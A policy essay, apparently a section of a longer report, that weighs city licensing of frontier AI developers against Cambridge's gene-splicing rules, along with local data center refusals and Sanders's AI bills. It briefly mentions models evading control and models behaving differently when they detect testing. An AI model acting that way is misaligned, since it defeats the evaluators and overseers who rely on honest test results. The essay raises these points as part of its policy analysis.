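Cambridge's inspectors can see much of what they need, including warning signs, sinks, lab coats, controlled doors and safety cabinets that display their performance ratings. In an AI office they would see desks and laptops, and the useful evidence would be in records showing who can copy the weights, when the company tested a model, who approved its release and whether anyone objected.

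The company could keep those records on servers in another state, so the city would have to require the company to hand them over as a condition of the permit. The city would also need a fair procedure. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that a business may refuse a fire inspector entry to its private premises until the inspector has a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest records to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand first.

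Secret government work would be another barrier. A city that copied Boston's ban on classified research would be trying to keep out developers that do secret military work, and would risk a lawsuit like the one Oakland lost.

One part of Cambridge's system would transfer well to AI. A company that builds a BSL-3 laboratory must hire an outside firm to check the laboratory, and the city can reject a firm that lacks experience. A city could make an AI developer pay for an outside evaluation and reserve the right to refuse an unqualified evaluator. City staff would then judge the evaluator's qualifications, which is easier than judging the model.

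### Microbes and models

The comparison with gene splicing fails on some points and holds on others.

| | Gene splicing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hazard is | In a laboratory in the city | In files on computers that are usually elsewhere |
| How it gets out | A spill or an infected worker | Theft, a model evading control, or the company's own release |
| Who is exposed first | Workers and neighbors | Anyone the model or its users can reach online |
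| How inspectors check containment | Mostly by sight and from equipment ratings | From access records and security tests |
| How anyone measures the danger | Laboratory tests of the organism | Specialist tests that can miss abilities |
| How to clean up | Decontaminate the rooms | Delete the files, if no one else has a copy |
| What it takes to leave | Another suitable laboratory | Another office |

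The most important difference is that AI models can be copied. Cambridge requires a company that stops its research to decontaminate its floors, benches and equipment and send the city proof. A developer could delete a model from its own computers, but no inspector could confirm that a thief or a customer had no copy. Developers also train models remotely, so a rule about an office applies to the people who work on a model and little else.

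AI models are also harder to test than the organisms covered by the 1977 ordinance. That ordinance required laboratories to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, a routine procedure with a clear result. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires experts in both AI and weapons, and a model may do poorly only because the testers prompted it badly. Bloomington's council cited tests in which models, unlike bacteria, behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested.

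Cambridge's residents never measured how dangerous gene splicing was. They relied on procedures, training and reports from workers, all of which a city could ask of an AI company. The hazard was not purely local either, because an escaped microbe could have spread around the world. But Cambridge's residents would probably have caught the disease first, which gave the city a clear local reason to act, whereas an AI company's neighbors face no greater danger than people on another continent.

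### What could stand in for the NIH guidelines

The Cambridge board could adopt the NIH guidelines rather than invent a safety standard. Three things could serve as a standard for AI today, but each has a gap.

Each developer writes its own published framework and can change it, so a city that enforced these frameworks would hold cautious companies to stricter promises than careless ones.

Government institutes employ people who can test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models mainly by agreement with developers. Their findings would help a city board, but they don't amount to a set of rules, and no institute has to share unpublished results with a city.

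Independent audits would be closest to what a board needs, because an auditor could tell residents whether a company had followed its framework. The FRONTIER Act would require them nationally if Congress passed it. But an audit that uses the developer's own framework as its standard inherits that framework's weaknesses. New York City's law on hiring software has a related limitation. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law's audits established that companies had followed a procedure and left fixing any problems to other mechanisms.

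A board could write its own standard, but that would take expertise that even the national institutes are still developing.

### Speech, commerce and trade secrets

Even in a state that allowed the ordinance, a developer could challenge it under the US Constitution. Such a challenge would be a serious obstacle, though it would not necessarily defeat every clause.

A city licensing rule would carry the most First Amendment risk if it required a company to get a permit before publishing a model's weights, because courts are especially hostile to licenses for speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs,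 because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Model weights seem closer to the second case, since no one can read billions of numbers as an argument. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the question.

The hypothetical ordinance avoids this by regulating a company's conduct rather than publication, but its reporting duties are more open to legal challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because this forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could make the same argument against a city that demanded its opinion on the risk of catastrophe. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose facts, such as dates, incidents and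 the names of outside evaluators.

**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states and cities may not unduly burden that trade. A city cannot favor local businesses over outsiders. In *Dean Milk Co. v. City of Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that milk sold in the city as pasteurized had to come from a plant within five miles. A rule that treats everyone alike usually survives unless its burden on trade clearly outweighs its local benefits.

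*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made local rules easier to defend. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the industry's challenge and declined to hold that laws are nearly always invalid if they change behavior in other states. Requirements to register and report incidents would probably survive a similar challenge. A clause that let one city delay a model's release worldwide would be much more vulnerable, because the burden would fall on users everywhere and the city would struggle to name a benefit specific to its residents.

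**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so a government that discloses one may have to pay for it. Monsanto's claim depended on whether the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted its data. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public.

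Local biology rules already address confidentiality. Cambridge applicants may black out confidential details, and if the committee cannot assess the application without them, it discusses them in a closed session. California lets AI developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. A city could combine the two approaches, but it could not exempt incident reports from the public records law, as California did, because a city cannot change a state statute. A developer might therefore worry that a journalist could obtain the board's files, although public records laws generally protect trade secrets.

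### What a board would cost

Boston's biosafety program gives a rough idea of what it costs a city to regulate technical work. The City of Boston's *Public Health* (2026) budgets $177,000 from biosafety permits for fiscal 2027 to pay for the program's director and outside experts. The city also spent $162,958 of its own money on biological safety in fiscal 2024, according to the City of Boston's *Public Health* (2025), before it merged that budget line into a larger program. If it still spends about that much, the total is roughly $340,000 a year, or about $1,400 for each of the 243 laboratories Boston had in June 2024.

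An AI board would oversee far fewer companies but would need more expensive staff. This estimate starts from Boston's spending, but the other figures are assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Director, consultant and committee support | $340,000 | Boston's biosafety program |
| Two technical staff | $600,000 | $300,000 each, including benefits |
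| Outside tests of four models | $600,000 | $150,000 each |
| Lawyers | $250,000 | Allowance for a court challenge |
| **Total** | **$1,790,000** | |

If five developers shared the bill, each would pay about $358,000. Boston already charges its BSL-4 laboratory much more than the others, at $60,000 a year under the 2019 fees compared with $500 for a small gene-splicing laboratory. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of running its disclosure system, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

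Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than expertise. The two technical staff would earn well below what developers pay, and they would face companies with thousands of employees. The whole budget would equal less than 0.04% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Boston did not try to match the expertise of its university's scientists. The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Consultant* lists duties such as checking training records, verifying that staff follow written procedures, reviewing new research plans and joining inspections. Most of those tasks have an equivalent at an AI company.

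The staff of a board that depends on permit fees have a reason to avoid displeasing the laboratories that pay them. If Boston's 2019 rates still apply, one laboratory supplies about a third of the program's permit income. An AI board with five permit holders would lose a fifth of its fees if one left.

### The case for a local permit

The strongest argument for city licensing or review is that it could be legally binding. In a state without a frontier AI law, a developer's safety framework is voluntary unless another law makes it binding. A city could make it enforceable without waiting for the state or Congress, as Cambridge did for private gene splicing. The argument is weaker in states that have passed a frontier AI law, and the laws in California and Illinois cover many of the most important offices.

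A city might also hear about problems sooner than a distant agency. Boston has a biosafety working group that includes the city's health, fire, police and ambulance services, the FBI and the heads of the city's high-containment laboratories. A similar group for AI would give a developer's security staff someone to call if thieves took equipment or a threatening person appeared at the office. It would help much less with an incident on a server, which patrol officers and fire inspectors would not see.

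Public explanation is easier to defend. The Cambridge hearings made scientists explain their work to people who did not depend on them. Frontier developers publish long technical documents, but they rarely have to answer residents' follow-up questions in front of officials who can withhold a permit. A company could prepare bland answers, but evasion would be easier to spot if the board published its questions.

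Whistleblowers may gain the most from city oversight. California's AI act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A software engineer or security guard falls outside that group, although the state's general whistleblower law may still apply. A city office could take anonymous reports from anyone who works in the building, as Boston requires laboratories to allow. If the city did not understand a report, it could still pass it to a state or federal agency that does, and it could punish retaliation without settling the technical question.

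### The case against

The most serious objection is that a permit could reassure people without protecting them. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest testing any AI rule by four things: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where people can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. The hypothetical ordinance only partly addresses the first two, because the people affected live everywhere and the city tracks only what the company reports. Residents could complain to the board, but the board could not correct a model. Gaikwad and colleagues call this danger "legitimacy before protection," in which a visible process builds trust before anyone has a real remedy. They developed the idea by studying how North Carolina governs its own AI systems and present it as a risk to test, so it is not a finding about private laboratories.

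A board could reduce the risk by stating plainly what it had checked. It could honestly say "The company tested this model before release and reported two incidents" rather than "This model is safe," a claim that residents could not support.

Opponents would also say that state or national regulators could do all of this better. That is true of testing models, which requires specialists, access to secret information and authority over every developer. It is less clear for hearing from local workers or holding a public meeting. A city also cannot rely on a state or national regulator that does not exist, as was the case in Cambridge in 1977.

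The objection that a company would leave is stronger against strict clauses than mild ones. Few companies would move hundreds of researchers to avoid a form and an annual hearing, but some might to keep inspectors from reading their internal records. Cambridge kept its biologists partly because they wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. San Francisco's concentration of AI talent may keep developers there in the same way, but a smaller city with one branch office would have little to keep a developer from leaving.

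These objections point toward a narrower ordinance that requires registration, prompt reports of listed incidents, an anonymous channel for workers and one public hearing a year. Without technical staff or model tests, it would cost closer to Boston's $340,000 than to $1.8 million. It would also avoid most of the constitutional problems. But while residents could learn that something had gone wrong with a model, the city could not use this ordinance to stop the company from training the next one.

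## Would local limits change the course of AI, and should they?

Local governments would struggle to license AI models, but they can often refuse to permit the data centers that house the chips. Such refusals have probably slowed AI very little so far, because developers can usually build elsewhere and because better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. Refusals would matter more if they spread across whole regions, or if a state or Congress imposed similar limits. People disagree about whether a town should use its zoning power to influence a technology that affects everyone. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed two federal bills that take up local demands.

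### How a refusal could slow AI

A developer that loses a site has fewer chips than it planned, so it must train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. If it finds another site, it gets the chips months later and may pay more, for example by building its own power plant. Currence, a firm that tracks large data centers, found that sites generating some or all of their own power made up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*).

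Extra cost alone is unlikely to stop a frontier developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI. The $20 million that Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated from its data center developers equals less than five hours of that spending.

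A developer also has several ways to make up for a lost site:

- **Another county.** Most counties had no recorded restriction in October 2026, although no one has traced where refused projects went.
- **Another country.** Developers already use sites abroad, and American counties have no say over those.
- **Existing data centers.** OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for inference. A company with that split could lose a tenth of its computing and keep its research intact by cutting inference by a fifth. Customers would get slower or more expensive service. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a lab divides its computing, which would help outsiders notice such a shift.
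- **Better algorithms.** A company can get more capability from the chips it already has.

### Five counties

Suppose a developer needs one site and has five suitable counties to choose from. Each county refuses with probability 0.3, and no county's decision affects another's. The chance that all five refuse, leaving the developer without a site, is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24% (roughly 1 in 400).

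The figure of 0.3 is an assumption. By October 2026, 27% of counties with a recorded project had adopted some restriction, but many restrictions do not stop a particular project, so 0.3 is probably too high.

Refusals may also spread between neighbors. Suppose the counties decide in turn, and each one refuses with probability 0.6 if the county before it refused, but only about 0.17 if that county accepted. Any single county still refuses 30% of the time, but the chance that all five refuse is 0.3 × 0.6⁴, or 3.9%, which is 16 times what it would be if they decided independently.

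Now suppose that each county takes six months to decide, whatever its answer, and that the developer applies to one county at a time.

| | Independent decisions | Refusals spread |
|---|---|---|
| All five refuse | 0.24% | 3.9% |
| Average wait | 8.6 months | 9.9 months |
| Chance of waiting 18 months or more | 9% | 18% |

Delay is therefore a much more common result than complete failure. Even if the first county approves, the developer has lost six months. It can avoid longer waits by applying to all five counties at once, but it must then prepare five applications.

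The number of candidate counties also matters. If there are ten, the chance that all refuse is about six in a million if they decide independently, but three in a thousand if refusals spread. There may be few candidates, because a willing county also needs a strong enough grid. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, explain that a region with surplus energy may still have little spare capacity at the point where a large site would connect. A state can also rule out all of its counties in one decision.

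### How much planned capacity has opposition removed?

Currence counted about 190 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) of capacity announced since 2024. About 16 GW was due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and Currence expected 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity to be late. The construction figure may be out of date, because Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) attributed the same numbers to Sightline Climate research that Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February.

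The best count of data center capacity cancelled over local opposition is Heatmap's, at 4.7 GW in 2025. That is about 2.5% of the 190 GW announced. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares it with the 106 GW that BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need by 2035, and it is about 4% of that. Both percentages are rough. The 2.5% is too low because developers will never build some of the announced capacity, and cancellations rose in 2026.

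No one appears to have published a reliable estimate of the share of delays that local opposition causes. Sightline Climate listed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition together as causes of delay. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were. This is supported by the fact that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late, before localities had adopted most of their restrictions.

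Individual cases show why the causes are hard to separate. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250 MW data center after protests and petitions. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. A tracker could reasonably attribute the cancellation to opposition, regulation or delay.

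### How much does progress depend on computing power?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's act uses that threshold to define a frontier developer, so it could miss a company with very capable models.

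Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it may fall by a factor of 16 to 60 each year for developers matching a level others have already reached. If that is right, slowing the leading company would do little to hold back the ones behind it.

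But computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Combining this with Anthropic's spending, which has grown about fourfold a year, gives a rough idea of what a shortage would do:

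| Computing lost | Time to grow back | Slowdown in software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 weeks | 2% |
| 20% | 2 months | 10% |
| 50% | 6 months | 27% |

The cancellations of 2025 are closest to the first row of the table, so they probably delayed the leading developers by days or weeks at most. The table assumes that computing grows as fast as spending and that the company cuts research and inference equally. Companies would probably cut research less than inference, which would shorten the delay.

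The formula is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Tadepalli, METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra chips a company would buy to keep its faster researchers busy, and that this favors rules restricting research computing. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

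Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A company short of chips would miss part of that gain. Davidson still expects the effect to be small by the measures of progress that companies use.

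### Should a town have a say?

One argument for local control is that people who bear a risk should help decide whether to accept it. This applies to a data center's noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, which fall mainly on people nearby. It applies less clearly to AI. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone affected by a decision deserves a vote, almost everyone in the world deserves a vote on almost everything. By that principle, residents near a data center should have a say over the models inside it, but that say would not be limited to them.

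A more practical argument is that towns can act while Congress does not. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." The comparison fits this argument because local officials inspect many food trucks.

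Local action has also pushed higher governments to respond. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for data centers above 20 MW. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and in July she ordered a narrower pause that covers only discretionary environmental permits for sites above 50 MW. WilmerHale describes similar bills in six other states, and a Republican congressman has proposed tying federal tax credits for data centers to community benefit agreements. But these measures mostly concern electricity, water and payments to neighbors, so they are better evidence that towns can spread local demands than that they can spread concern about AI.

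Opponents answer that a town should not decide a national question. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a single national standard for AI models, and WilmerHale warns that city rules on data centers will add to a patchwork of state and county ones. That objection is strong when a city tries to control how a company trains a model, but weaker when a city refuses to host a data center, because the company can still ask another county, and localities routinely refuse factories and landfills that serve people elsewhere.

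Refusals may also favor residents who are already organized. The economist William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners dominate local politics because most of their wealth is in one house, whose value depends on what the town allows nearby. Data center disputes only partly fit this explanation. Few moratoriums mention property values, renters pay electricity bills too, and voters chose the restrictive side in all 42 ballot questions Miklian studied, usually by wide margins.

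If organized towns refuse data centers, the projects may go to places less able to object. The sociologist Robert Bullard documented this pattern in *Dumping in Dixie* (1990), which found that landfills and incinerators in the American South often ended up in Black communities. Data center projects have spread from established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural areas, according to Rogelberg, but cheaper land could explain that just as well as local refusals. The places with the weakest legal powers, such as Texas counties, are not always poor, and a poor town may want the tax revenue.

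The last objection is that if American localities blocked enough capacity, developers in rival countries, especially China, could gain ground. At present the loss is too small for this to matter much, but a national limit would make the objection serious. Sanders replies that the United States and China should negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

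### Should opposition to AI and to data centers go together?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez oppose new data centers partly because of what companies will do with them. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) says the aim is to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up." It also cites more than 100 local moratoriums in support of a national one. Concern about AI draws national attention to local fights over data centers, which in turn give people worried about AI something concrete to stop.

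But the causes can conflict. A developer can satisfy complaints about noise and water without making its AI any safer, and a ban on data centers can block computing unrelated to the most powerful models. People who want to slow AI also have more direct methods. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed limits based on what models can do, and Bloomington's ordinance targeted superintelligence without mentioning buildings.

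The mixture carries a risk for opponents of data centers too. Rogelberg reported that opposition is bipartisan or mainly Republican in South Carolina, South Dakota and Michigan, where Republicans object to secrecy, higher bills and changes to the character of an area. Some of them might leave a campaign aimed mainly at stopping AI.

### Sanders's two bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June. The act covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with liquid cooling or very high power use per server rack. Its definition separates AI chips from ordinary servers more precisely than Seattle's does.

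The bill is also much stricter than most local pauses. It would stop projects already under construction, which local moratoriums usually exempt, and it has no end date. Before the pause could end, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's economic gains with workers, and protect the environment and household electricity bills. Communities would gain the power to approve or reject a data center, and new sites would have to create union jobs without government subsidies. Even if AI proved safe, the pause would continue until Congress met the other conditions and expressly ended it.

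Sanders and Casar announced the second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would create a federal department to monitor advanced AI and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

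The two bills would close different routes around a local refusal:

| Route | Data center bill | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Another county | Nationwide pause | Nationwide ban |
| Another country | No chip exports for AI to countries without comparable laws | International agreements and export controls |
| Existing data centers | No upgrades, but current chips keep running | Pause on advanced AI development, wherever the chips are |
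| Better algorithms | Still available during the pause | Pause on advanced AI development |

The second bill addresses algorithms because it regulates AI systems rather than buildings, but it needs a workable definition of "advanced," which Sanders and Casar's summary does not provide. If Congress used California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the pause would not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

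Cappelletti reported that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it anyway. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity."
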